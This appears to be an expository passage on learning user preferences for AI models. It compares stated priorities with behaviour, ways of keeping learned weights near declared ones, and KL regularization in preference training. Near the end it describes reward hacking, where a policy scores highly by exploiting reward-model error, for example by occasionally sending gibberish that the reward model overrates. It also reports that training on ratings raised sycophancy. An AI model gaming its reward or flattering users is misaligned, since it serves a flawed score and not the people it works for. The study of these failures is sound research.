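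Ranking algorithms can influence even choices that look deliberate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter). Users who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's ranked feed engaged more and shifted towards conservative opinions, but the reverse switch had no comparable effect. This was partly because users had started following conservative activists while on the ranked feed and kept following them after returning to the chronological one. An analyst who later treated those follows as independent evidence of what the users wanted would be partly measuring the feed's influence.

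### What "factual" means to the person who asked for it

People's stated priorities for AI assistants are often abstract. In PRISM, the 2023 dataset on which Kirk and colleagues trained their personalised models, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety before they talked to any model. Each participant then wrote prompts and rated every answer, from up to four models, on a scale of 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 answers to test whether people who say a quality matters to them reward it more.

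The result depends on how one measures the quality. Chen and colleagues first used features of the text, such as the number of warnings and caveats for safety. They then tried combinations of text features chosen to match people's impressions, and finally other participants' average impression of the model that wrote the answer. The table shows how many extra rating points a quality added when a person's priority for it was one standard deviation higher.

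| How the quality was measured | Extra rating points |
| --- | --- |
| A text feature designed for it | 0.00 |
| A combination of text features | 0.33 |
| Other participants' impressions of the model | 0.85 |

People who said they cared about factual answers favoured models that others found factual, but not answers with more numbers and names, which was the text measure of factuality. One explanation is that people know what they mean by "factual" and counting numbers and names doesn't capture it. But averaging many people's impressions also removes noise, which would favour the last row in any case. General quality is a less likely explanation, because the effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with impressions of a different trait.

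Length, which the survey did not cover, had a much larger effect than any of these qualities. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher. Some participants asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments, and those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight when rating other conversations, including later ones. If the relation is linear, someone who asked for shorter answers every time would give longer answers roughly no bonus. Participants' relative priorities among the seven abstract qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length.

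Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation the model hadn't seen. A model trained on everyone's ratings pooled together, with no information about the individual, was right 65.8% of the time. They added various kinds of information to it:

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Adding stated priorities (four methods) | −0.23 to +0.02 |
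| Adding weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Adding requests about length and style from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Adding demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Using a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

No information about individual participants improved accuracy by more than 0.13 points. Their stated priorities helped little, but their own past ratings did no better. Most participants had only about six conversations, and the weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half. People did seem to differ in stable ways, especially over length, but six conversations were too few to show what each person preferred.

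Two lottery choices were as useful as a written prompt because lotteries have only a few numerical features and the experimenters picked informative pairs. The evening planner is an intermediate case. It has just three goals and could collect data from hundreds of evenings, but nobody chose those evenings to be informative. If it always offers a choice between a hard gym session and a good film, it could collect a year of data and learn very little about how its user would weigh a pleasant walk.

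### The same people two years later

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the original participants after about 22 months and showed them the statements they had written about how an AI should behave. The share using language models every day had grown from 5% to 32% in that time, but 92% agreed that their old statement still represented their preferences. When invited to edit it, 47% did, mostly with small changes.

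This is good evidence that people regard their stated priorities as more than passing whims. It may overstate how stable those priorities are, since people like to stay consistent with what they said before, and a general wish for honest answers is easy to endorse twice. Someone who once gave health a weight of 0.5 might still endorse that weight even if they now live quite differently.

The participants also compared the individually trained Llama with three other models, without knowing which was which. One was the off-the-shelf version, one was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and one was given a description of the user in its prompt, based either on her demographics alone or on a summary of her demographics, statement and past conversations. Participants chose the individually trained model's first answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the off-the-shelf model's 22.0%,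 and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, the individually trained model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on a 100-point scale.

The poor result for descriptions gives users who carefully fill in a settings page some reason for concern, though perhaps not much. The prompted models did worse largely because they gave shorter answers, and they were small by current standards. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models.

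Training on ratings increased sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale and relationship-seeking by 0.63, and participants rated conversations higher when they had more of both. Yet their written statements included requests for honesty and for admitting uncertainty, which flattery undermines. Ratings are explicit judgments made in the moment, and a model trained on enough of them can develop habits that its users' instructions would have discouraged.

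Different measures of what a person prefers also disagree. Participants' ratings and the amounts they said they would pay gave the same favourite model 72% of the time. Their explicit judgments matched their behaviour (which model they wrote to first and how much they typed) only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. Typing is a crude signal, since someone may write more because the last answer was useless. But even explicit ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time, which limits how accurate any prediction could be.

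Participants strongly preferred being asked. On average, they rated methods that use explicit input 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, against 52.5 for methods that infer preferences. Written instructions scored about 76, while tracking facial expressions or eye movements by camera scored about 36. Learning from the full chat history scored about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for leaving the user in control. An assistant that watches its user could therefore gain a little accuracy but lose some of the user's trust.

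### Which declarations to rely on

A stated priority deserves the most weight when it is concrete enough to check. Requests for shorter answers predicted what people rewarded, but broad priorities didn't, so it is probably better to ask the evening planner's user for a goal like "exercise on two evenings a week" than for a weight of 0.5. The assistant can follow that goal with little interpretation, and both it and the user can tell whether she exercised.

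Abstract priorities are better evidence of which goals matter than of their exact weights. Nobody in these experiments showed that they could tell a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.4. A user's choices can also help show what she counts as healthy. If she turns down the gym but accepts every walk, the planner might raise its estimate of how well walks suit her before it infers that she has stopped caring about health. That flexibility needs some supervision, because the planner could otherwise start counting time on the sofa as healthy.

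For ordinary matters of taste, such as which cuisine a user likes or how far she will travel for a concert, the assistant should start from what she says but let a few informative choices override it. She is unlikely to mind if it notices that she enjoys Thai food more than she said. However, measurements show that behaviour predicts choices only a few points better than stated priorities do, and when the assistant has only a short history of her choices, it may do best to rely on what most people like.

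Goals that she declared because she expected to fall short of them need different treatment. If her log shows mostly television, that confirms she had a reason to ask for help. It doesn't justify lowering the weight on health, even if the log accurately predicts that she will watch more television. The news-article experiment is more relevant to these goals, although reading one article is very different from how someone spends months of evenings. The planner could ask her, for each goal, whether she wants her past choices to count. People are poor judges of which method better predicts their choices, but this question is about what she wants the assistant to do with the prediction.

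## How can learned weights be held near declared ones?

The user of the evening planner declared weights of 0.5 for health, 0.3 for family and 0.2 for entertainment, but the weights that best fit her behaviour are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The designers need a rule that combines the two sets into the weights the planner acts on. They could count the declaration as evidence alongside her choices, penalise movement away from it, or limit how far the weights can move. Two such rules can produce identical weights one month and different plans for most of her evenings a few months later, because they respond differently as the log of her choices grows.

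Television has the same two ratings as exercise, but with health and entertainment swapped, so exercise scores higher whenever health has the larger weight, and the two plans tie when the weights are equal.

### Counting the declaration as evidence

The designers can treat the user's declared weights as a Bayesian prior, to be revised as data arrive, and they have to decide how many observations, $k$, the prior should count as. Suppose that an observation is an evening on which the planner can tell which goal the user put first. With $k = 20$, the declaration counts as 20 imaginary evenings, and the user put health first on 10 of them, family on six and entertainment on four. If 20 real evenings then match the behaviour-fitted weights, they add four, six and 10. The totals are 14, 12 and 14 out of 40, so the learned weights are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35.

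In general, if $d$ is a goal's declared weight, $f$ its behaviour-fitted weight and $n$ the number of real evenings, the learned weight is

$$w = (1-s)\,d + s\,f, \qquad s = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

where $s$ is the data's share of the result. After 180 evenings the share is 0.9 and the weights are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.47. Television has been ahead since the 21st evening. A larger $k$ delays this, and $k = 365$ would keep exercise ahead for a year, but no finite $k$ prevents it.

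This is reasonable if each evening is a noisy but unbiased sign of what she wants. But if she gives in to temptation every night, 180 evenings of data give a very precise estimate of the temptation, which the formula treats as her values.

The designers can build that doubt into the rule. Suppose they allow for a bias in her behaviour that stays the same however long they watch. Let $r$ be the variance they expect in this bias, divided by the variance they expect in the declaration's own error. The data's share becomes

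$$s = \frac{n}{n(1+r)+k}$$

With $r = 0$ this is the original rule. With $r = 1$, which means doubting her words and her behaviour equally, television's share is a third after 20 evenings and 47% after 180. It never reaches a half, so exercise always stays ahead, though by a shrinking margin. With $r = 0.9$, television eventually overtakes exercise. The designers can't determine from the log which $r$ is right because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and biases.

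### A penalty that doesn't fade

Another approach is to look for weights that fit her behaviour, but charge for their distance from the declaration. With squared distances, the planner minimises

$$\sum_i (w_i - f_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - d_i)^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w = (f + \lambda d)/(1+\lambda)$. The data's share is $1/(1+\lambda)$, and the number of evenings doesn't appear in it. With λ at 1, the weights are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 after 20 evenings and still 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 after 2,000.

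This method and the Bayesian rule can differ by only one line of code. If the program adds up the errors over all evenings, the total grows with each evening recorded, and a fixed penalty has less and less influence. If it averages them, the penalty keeps its influence. Two engineers could therefore both report that they had "regularised towards the declared priorities" and have built assistants that behave very differently a year later.

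A constant penalty also allows large changes when there is little data. Suppose the planner has data from only one evening, when she watched television. Weights fitted to that evening alone would be 0, 0 and 1, so with λ at 1 the planner's weights would move to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. The Bayesian rule with $k = 20$ would move them only to 0.48, 0.29 and 0.24. The version with a bias term avoids both problems because its weights move slowly at first and stop short of the behaviour-fitted weights.

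Some assistants drift back towards a reference point that the user never chose. In the proactive assistant that Xuan and colleagues built, negative feedback increases a "steering strength" for each kind of preference, such as timing or tone. The software clips this strength to a fixed range and shrinks it when no recent feedback supports it. The assistant then returns towards the behaviour it learned from 1,000 simulated people, so a user who stopped giving feedback would gradually get an assistant suited to the average simulated person.

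### What a KL penalty does to the weights

Suppose the designers measure both distances by KL divergence, with the learned weights as the first distribution. They minimise

$$(1-s)\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{d_i} + s\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{w_i}{f_i}$$

subject to the weights adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero for each goal shows that $\ln w_i$ must equal $(1-s)\ln d_i + s\ln f_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every goal. Therefore

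$$w_i = \frac{d_i^{\,1-s} f_i^{\,s}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,1-s} f_j^{\,s}}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. At equal strength, health gets $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.316$, family 0.3 and entertainment 0.316. Dividing by their sum, 0.932, gives about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34.

*Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (Abdelnaby, Honor and Leahy, 2026) proves this result for robots that merge their maps of where a target might be. It also proves that the answer is the arithmetic average if the learned weights are the second argument of each divergence. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) similarly pairs squared distance with arithmetic averages and a generalised KL divergence with geometric ones. So "a KL penalty" could mean either rule unless its direction is specified.

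The geometric mean raises the weight on family to 0.32, although it is 0.30 in both sets of weights. Geometric averaging shrinks the two disputed weights, and rescaling then spreads the lost weight across all three goals. The effect is small here, but a user who looked at her settings might reasonably wonder why the weight on family had increased.

Geometric averaging of declared and learned weights gives low weights more influence than arithmetic averaging does. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes this point about experts who assign low probabilities. At the extreme, a goal declared at zero stays at zero whatever the user does. Abdelnaby and colleagues warn of the same problem in Bayesian updating. If a robot's software rounds the probability that a target is at some location down to zero, the robot can drive there, get a clear signal from the target, and still estimate that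 the target is somewhere else.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) uses geometric averaging to model an AI system as a coalition of smaller agents, and avoids this problem by assuming that no probability is zero. An assistant's designers would have to store some small number when a user types zero, and their choice of number can greatly change the learned weight. Suppose another user gives entertainment a weight of zero, then behaves just like the evening planner's user. If the software stores 0.02 for entertainment and subtracts the same amount from family, equal-strength geometric averaging gives entertainment a learned weight of 0.13. If it stores 0.001, the learned weight is 0.03. Arithmetic averaging gives about 0.25 in both cases.

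### Hard limits, floors and fixed rankings

Suppose a hard limit stops any weight from moving more than 0.1 from its declared value. Health must then stay between 0.4 and 0.6, family between 0.2 and 0.4, and entertainment between 0.1 and 0.3. The planner picks the permitted weights closest to the behaviour-fitted ones, a step called projection, and gets 0.4 for health, 0.3 for family and 0.3 for entertainment.

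Cutting each weight off at its own limit would have given the same answer here, but it doesn't always work. If her behaviour had pointed to 0.2 for health, 0.2 for family and 0.6 for entertainment, cutting off would give 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to only 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 would raise entertainment to 0.33, above its limit. Projection instead adds the missing 0.1 to family, because entertainment is already at its limit and raising health would move it even further from the data. The planner would then leave family at the 0.3 she declared, even though her behaviour suggested a lower weight.

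The planner can also combine the limit with gradual learning. If it uses the Bayesian rule with $k = 20$ and then applies the limit, the weight on health reaches 0.4 after 10 evenings. As long as her behaviour stays the same, later evenings change nothing.

A floor limits a weight only from below. With a floor of 0.3 on health alone, projection from the behaviour-fitted weights gives 0.3 for health, 0.25 for family and 0.45 for television. The floor guarantees health some influence, but television still has clearly the largest weight. Half of the weight added to health also comes from family, which neither the user's words nor her behaviour had called into question. Floors also add up when there are many goals. In the robots' case, Abdelnaby and colleagues calculate that a floor of 0.00001 on each of 10,000 map squares would use up a tenth of all the probability.

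The designers might instead preserve her ranking, with health at least as important as family and family at least as important as entertainment. This gives only weak protection, because the closest permitted weights to the learned 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are a third each, so exercise only ties with television. If each goal must also lead the next by at least 0.05, the weights become 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28, and exercise wins. A stricter ranking lets the first goal decide and uses the others only to break ties. The planner would then turn down dinner with her whole family for a marginally healthier evening alone, which she almost certainly didn't mean.

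*PaperFlow* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these devices in a system that recommends new scientific papers to researchers each day. The system caps how much any topic's weight can change in one round, so that a single click can't transform the profile. When a reader's interests seem to be shifting, it lowers the weights of old topics in steps of 0.08, but never below 0.05. It also keeps explicit rules, such as "always show papers by this author", separate from the learned weights, and a paper that matches a rule gets the top label whatever its score.

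The cap limits speed but not distance, because it applies to the change since the previous day. A topic with a weight of 0.5 could lose 0.08 at each step and reach the floor in six steps. PaperFlow outperformed five other recommenders on a benchmark of 24 simulated researchers, but that comparison was between whole systems and doesn't show how much the caps and floors contributed. (Whether a limit should move along with the learned weights is a separate question.)

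### Where a penalty and a limit part ways

With λ at 2, the squared penalty gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the same weights as the hard limit. This match illustrates a standard result for convex problems, which Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) set out in *Position*. A problem is convex, roughly, if its error surface is bowl-shaped and its permitted region has no dents or holes. For such problems, under mild conditions, the solution with a limit is also a solution with a penalty, if the penalty has the right coefficient.

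However, the right coefficient depends on the data. If the user's behaviour changes, a penalty tuned to match the limit no longer matches it:

| Behaviour-fitted weights | Learned weights with a limit of 0.1 | Learned weights with a penalty, λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.30, 0.22 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.30, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 |

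The limit allows small departures in full and blocks any movement beyond it, while the penalty allows a third of every departure. To match the limit, λ would have to be 0 in the first row and 3.5 in the last. Under the Bayesian rule, the penalty also weakens as data accumulate. To hold health at 0.4, $k$ would have to be 40 after 20 evenings and 360 after 180. The two approaches are therefore equivalent for one fixed dataset, but not for an assistant that keeps learning from new data.

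Sometimes no coefficient works well even for fixed data. Suppose the planner uses the behaviour-fitted weights and always proposes the plan with the highest total, and the designers try to make it propose exercise on half the evenings by adding a bonus to exercise. If the bonus is below 0.21, the planner never proposes exercise, and if it is above 0.21, the planner proposes it every night. At exactly 0.21 the plans tie, so the planner could propose any mixture of them. Ramirez and colleagues give a worse case, which is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. A penalty coefficient below 1 leads to the largest possible violation, a coefficient above 1 pushes $\sin x$ to zero, and no coefficient gives the right answer.

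They argue that this matters for neural networks, whose training problems are rarely convex. In one small experiment, they trained a classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. They also tried a method that automatically raises the coefficient while the model violates the constraint and lowers it when the model exceeds the target. This method reached the target with 15 of 20 settings and had 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked. Methods that adjust the coefficient can also oscillate.

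These difficulties don't arise with three goal weights, because projection is exact and takes no noticeable time. Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability applies more directly. Anyone can check whether a limit of 0.1 holds by looking at the learned weights, and raising it to 0.3 visibly relaxes the rule. Lowering the penalty weight λ from 2 to 0.2 relaxes the rule just as much, but it can pass for routine tuning. They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. A settings page that asks for three numbers doesn't show which of these the user had in mind.

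### From weights to evenings

The next table shows how the rules affect the choice between exercise and television. The last column assumes the planner chooses by the noisy rule with a temperature of 0.1.

| Source of the weights | Health, family, entertainment | Total for exercise | Total for television | Evenings with exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared priorities | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 89% |
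| Hard limit of 0.1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 67% |
| Bayesian, 20 evenings | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 50% |
| KL penalty, equal strength | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 50% |
| Bayesian, 180 evenings | 0.23, 0.30, 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Behaviour-fitted | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 11% |

Exercise still beats television at the hard limit, but this is partly luck, because a workout with a lower health rating could lose. Suppose the gym is closed and the alternative is a light workout, with a health rating of 0.6 instead of 0.8. With the declared priorities, the light workout scores 0.32 and television scores 0.21. With the weights at their limit, the light workout scores 0.27 and television wins with 0.28.

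The designers can check this in advance. If no weight moves by more than $\delta$, the gap between the totals of two plans, A and B, can't change by more than

$$\delta \sum_i \left| s_i^{A} - s_i^{B} \right|$$

For exercise and television, the ratings differ by 0.7 on health and 0.7 on entertainment, so a limit of 0.1 allows the gap to change by at most 0.14. Exercise starts 0.21 ahead, so it stays ahead. For the light workout, the differences are 0.5 and 0.7, so the gap can change by up to 0.12, enough to reverse its lead of 0.11. A user who cares about how she spends her evenings, rather than about the numbers in her profile, might prefer a planner that runs this check and asks her before a change in weights reverses a choice.

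### When words and choices contradict each other

All of these rules return a single set of weights, which doesn't show how much the user's stated priorities and behaviour disagreed. Someone who declared 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35 and behaved accordingly would have the same learned weights as the evening planner's user after 20 evenings, but the planner should be confident about the first person's weights and unsure about the second's.

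Using more sources of information about a person's goals usually helps, but a source can be wrong. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two data sources leaves less ambiguity than either one alone when each can settle something about the person's goals that the other can't. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language might be confident that she wants toast, and a method that learns from choices might be confident that she wants cake, so at least one of them would be wrong.

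The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods. In Alice's case, every possible account of what she wants is very unlikely according to one of the methods, so all the products are tiny, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a result that probably means little. If both methods have bell-shaped errors of the same width, the result is more sensible and lies halfway between the two estimates. But its variance is half that of either estimate, however far apart they are, so the assistant wrongly becomes more confident even when the methods contradict each other.

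Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather the assistant become less certain. In another of their examples, Alice tells an assistant that she wants the shortest flight, though she has usually booked cheap ones. The options cost \$1, \$2, \$6 and \$9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively. Suppose her words imply a weight of 9 on time and 1 on cost, and her history implies the reverse. The \$9 flight is best by her words and the \$1 flight by her history, but averaging the two sets of weights makes the \$2 flight best. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the assistant should treat all four flights as possible favourites and ask her before it books.

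Their proposed method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design or MIRD, mixes behaviours instead of weights. For the evening planner it would work roughly as follows:

1. Work out what the planner would do with the declared priorities, and what it would do with the behaviour-fitted weights.
2. Pick a proportion at random, such as 30% to 70%, and simulate a log that mixes the two kinds of evening in that proportion.
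3. Find the weights that best explain the simulated log.
4. Repeat many times, and keep the whole collection of weights as a picture of what she might want.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that acting on any set of weights in this collection is at least as good for the user, by her true values, as acting on the worse of the two original sets. Averaging the weights has no such guarantee. Suppose the evening planner can also offer a paid online dance class, rated 0.5 for health and 0.5 for entertainment. The class scores 0.35 under both the declared priorities and the behaviour-fitted weights, coming second to exercise under the former and to television under the latter. Under the averaged weights it comes first. If she hates spending money, which nobody asked her about, the class could be worse for her than either exercise or television. MIRD would mix exercise with television and never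 propose the class.

That protection can leave her worse off. If the ratings cover everything she cares about, the class is a good compromise, giving her 0.35 whichever set of weights is right, while alternating between exercise and television gives her an average of 0.315. MIRD also doesn't fully allow for the possibility that her declared weight is right for health while the weight learned from her behaviour is right for entertainment. A variant covers such combinations but leaves the assistant less sure how to act.

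The experiments were small and took place in a simulated kitchen, where an agent could turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or toast. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, the best action was to make dough, which is useful for both, and then wait. MIRD and its variant were the least likely to let one source overwhelm the other, although they sometimes did nothing. The evening planner could similarly book a gym class that the user can cancel, and ask her about it later.

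### Enforcing what the user has confirmed

Weights suit goals that can be traded off against each other, but some instructions aren't meant to be traded off. For these, an assistant can use a rule that a program checks before the assistant answers. In *Recall Isn't Enough*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for personal decisions in areas such as careers, relationships and investments. They argue that personalised assistants often fail after finding the right information, for example by treating a firm boundary as a mild preference or treating a passing hint as a firm boundary.

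One system keeps a "contract", a list of checkable conditions that the user has confirmed. Preferences it has only inferred are left out. For each request, the system selects relevant evidence, giving priority to what the contract requires and to rare but decisive facts. A language model then drafts possible recommendations in a structured form. A validator ranks them first by how many conditions they break, then by how much required evidence they lack, and last by how useful they seem, so usefulness cannot make up for a broken condition. If every draft fails, the system requests missing information, checks whether the user wants to revise a condition, or declines to answer. In one example, a user considering a job in another city has ruled out new unsecured debt and any loss of the time she spends each week caring for a relative. If a draft would reduce that time, the system points out the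 conflict and makes no recommendation.

Tang and colleagues tested the system on 360 invented cases, many of which had no acceptable recommendation or lacked information needed to make one. The results below are for one language model, MiniMax-M2.7:

| System | Made a recommendation | Recommendations that broke a hard constraint | Recommendations that lost track of a later obligation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
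| User's whole history in the prompt | 78% | 13% | 45% |
| Validator without the evidence selection | 40% | 28% | 100% |
| Full system | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Reference version, given the right evidence | 61% | 0% | 0% |

The full system made a recommendation in 50% of cases, and even the version with ideal evidence did so in only 61%. With two other language models, the full system answered 60% and 51% of the time. When Tang and colleagues added the validator to ordinary prompting, it also eliminated the failures it could check for, but those systems answered only 0.3% to 9.2% of cases. An assistant can avoid mistakes by rarely answering, but the evidence selection let this one answer often enough to be usable.

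In the second row, more than a quarter of the recommendations that passed the validator still broke a constraint, because the test also counts constraints the validator doesn't check. The full system had no violations in this comparison, but in a separate test of its components, it made a recommendation in 84% of cases, and 6.3% of those recommendations broke a hard constraint. All of these tests measure whether the system respected constraints, not whether its advice was good.

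The largest drawback was forgetting. Tang and colleagues measured how often each system's answers used facts that were visible in the user's history but not included in the contract or its evidence. The model recalled 53% of these facts when the whole history was in the prompt, while the full system recalled 1.2%.

The evening planner could enforce "exercise on two evenings a week" or "nothing that ends after ten" in this way, but not the weight "health 0.5", which doesn't rule out any particular evening. If the user mentioned in passing that her knee had started to hurt, a planner that relied on the contract would probably miss it and book her a game of squash that met every condition she had confirmed.

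## What does KL regularization limit, and what does it leave free?

Whatever a chatbot built on a language model has learned about a user is spread across its parameters, not stored as three goal weights that its designers could hold near 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Developers therefore limit the model's policy instead, using KL regularization. They train the model to earn a high reward and penalize its KL divergence from a reference model.

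For a request $x$, let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ the probability that the reference model gives it, and $r(x,y)$ the score from the reward model. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient β is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence.

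The best policy has a simple formula. For a single request, define $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta \ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lets the two terms of the objective merge into one sum:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

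Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Training multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference towards high-reward answers. The evening planner's noisy choice rule is the special case in which β is the temperature and the reference gives every plan the same probability.

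Suppose the reference model proposes exercise (plan A) on 70% of evenings and television (plan B) on 30%, and that a reward model trained on the user's choices scores television 1 point higher. Training multiplies the odds of television, 3 to 7, by $e^{1/\beta}$:

| β | Television's lead in reward | Evenings with television | Divergence from the reference, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 41% | 0.03 |
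| 1 | 1 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 5 | 98% | 1.11 |

The second and last rows have the same β, but television's share is 54% in one and 98% in the other. A fixed β therefore doesn't cap divergence by itself, because a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty.

A cap does follow if all rewards stay within a range of width $R$. Training can then change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most $e^{R/\beta}$, so with $R$ and β both at 1, television's share can't exceed 54%. The divergence has a limit too. If $t = 1/\beta$ rises from zero, the divergence grows at a rate of $t$ times the variance of the reward, and a quantity that stays within a range of width $R$ has a variance of at most $R^2/4$. Adding up the growth gives

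$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{R^2}{8\beta^2}$$

For the table's second row, the bound is 0.125 nats and the actual figure is 0.122. The bound would apply to the evening planner's totals because they always lie between 0 and 1, but a learned reward model's scores often have no such limits.

### From nats to evenings

Few people have an intuition for nats, but Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on changes in behaviour. The probabilities of any event under two policies differ by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore changes the frequency of any kind of evening by at most 10 percentage points, so television could rise from 30% to at most 40%. Combining this with the bound for limited rewards gives a maximum change of $R/(4\beta)$. When $R$ and $\beta$ are both 1, that is 25 percentage points, close to the actual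 24.

The protection is often weaker in practice because developers usually average the divergence over many requests. Suppose they limit the average to 0.02 nats, and the user mentions that she's tired in one request out of ten. The model could leave its responses to the other nine unchanged and diverge by 0.2 nats on the tired evenings, which may well be when she most wanted help. That would be enough to raise television's share of those evenings from 30% to about 60%.

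A language model's divergence from the reference also includes changes in wording. If the user likes short replies, a model that learns this will diverge from the reference in nearly everything it writes, and the divergence adds up over the words of each reply. A planner that proposes television every night diverges from the reference by only 1.2 nats, or $\ln(1/0.3)$. A developer who allows several nats per reply to leave room for changes in style therefore doesn't limit the plans.

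A rare answer can become many times more common with little increase in KL divergence. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats. Whether training will do so depends on how much reward the answer earns.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. They show that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how quickly very large rewards become rare. The reward distribution is light-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks at least exponentially as $x$ grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

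If errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average learned reward within any KL budget, however small. Such a policy can raise the frequency of answers that score above a large threshold $t$ to $1/t$, which adds about $t \times 1/t = 1$ point or more to the average. The KL divergence is then roughly $1/t$ times the logarithm of the inverse of those answers' original frequency. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ rises. Raising the frequency to $100/t$ instead adds about 100 points, and the divergence still falls towards zero.

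The next table compares a light tail, where the chance of a score above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, with a heavy tail, where it is $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$. Each change raises the average reward by between 1 and 1.2 points.

| Change in the policy | KL cost with a light tail | KL cost with a heavy tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores above 100, once in 100 answers | 0.94 nats | 0.044 nats |
| Scores above 10,000, once in 10,000 answers | 1.00 nats | 0.009 nats |
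| Scores above 1,000,000, once in 1,000,000 answers | 1.00 nats | 0.001 nats |

If true value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can improve it only slightly, so nearly all of the gain in score is error. An evening planner of this kind would behave like the reference on 9,999 nights out of 10,000. On the remaining night it would send her something the reward model vastly overrates, perhaps a string of gibberish. This would give it an excellent average score without improving her evenings.

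When the reward is heavy-tailed, $Z$ is infinite and there is no best policy, so the formula for the best policy doesn't solve the problem. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the divergence doesn't solve it either, because policies like those in the table satisfy any such limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe, but it can introduce other errors. If developers cap a stock-trading agent's rewards at both a maximum and a minimum, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one when both fall below the minimum.

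If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true value of the best policy without limit. But independence is a demanding condition. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but ordinary ones noisily. The highest scores then go to overrated ordinary answers, so selecting harder for a high score mostly finds those.

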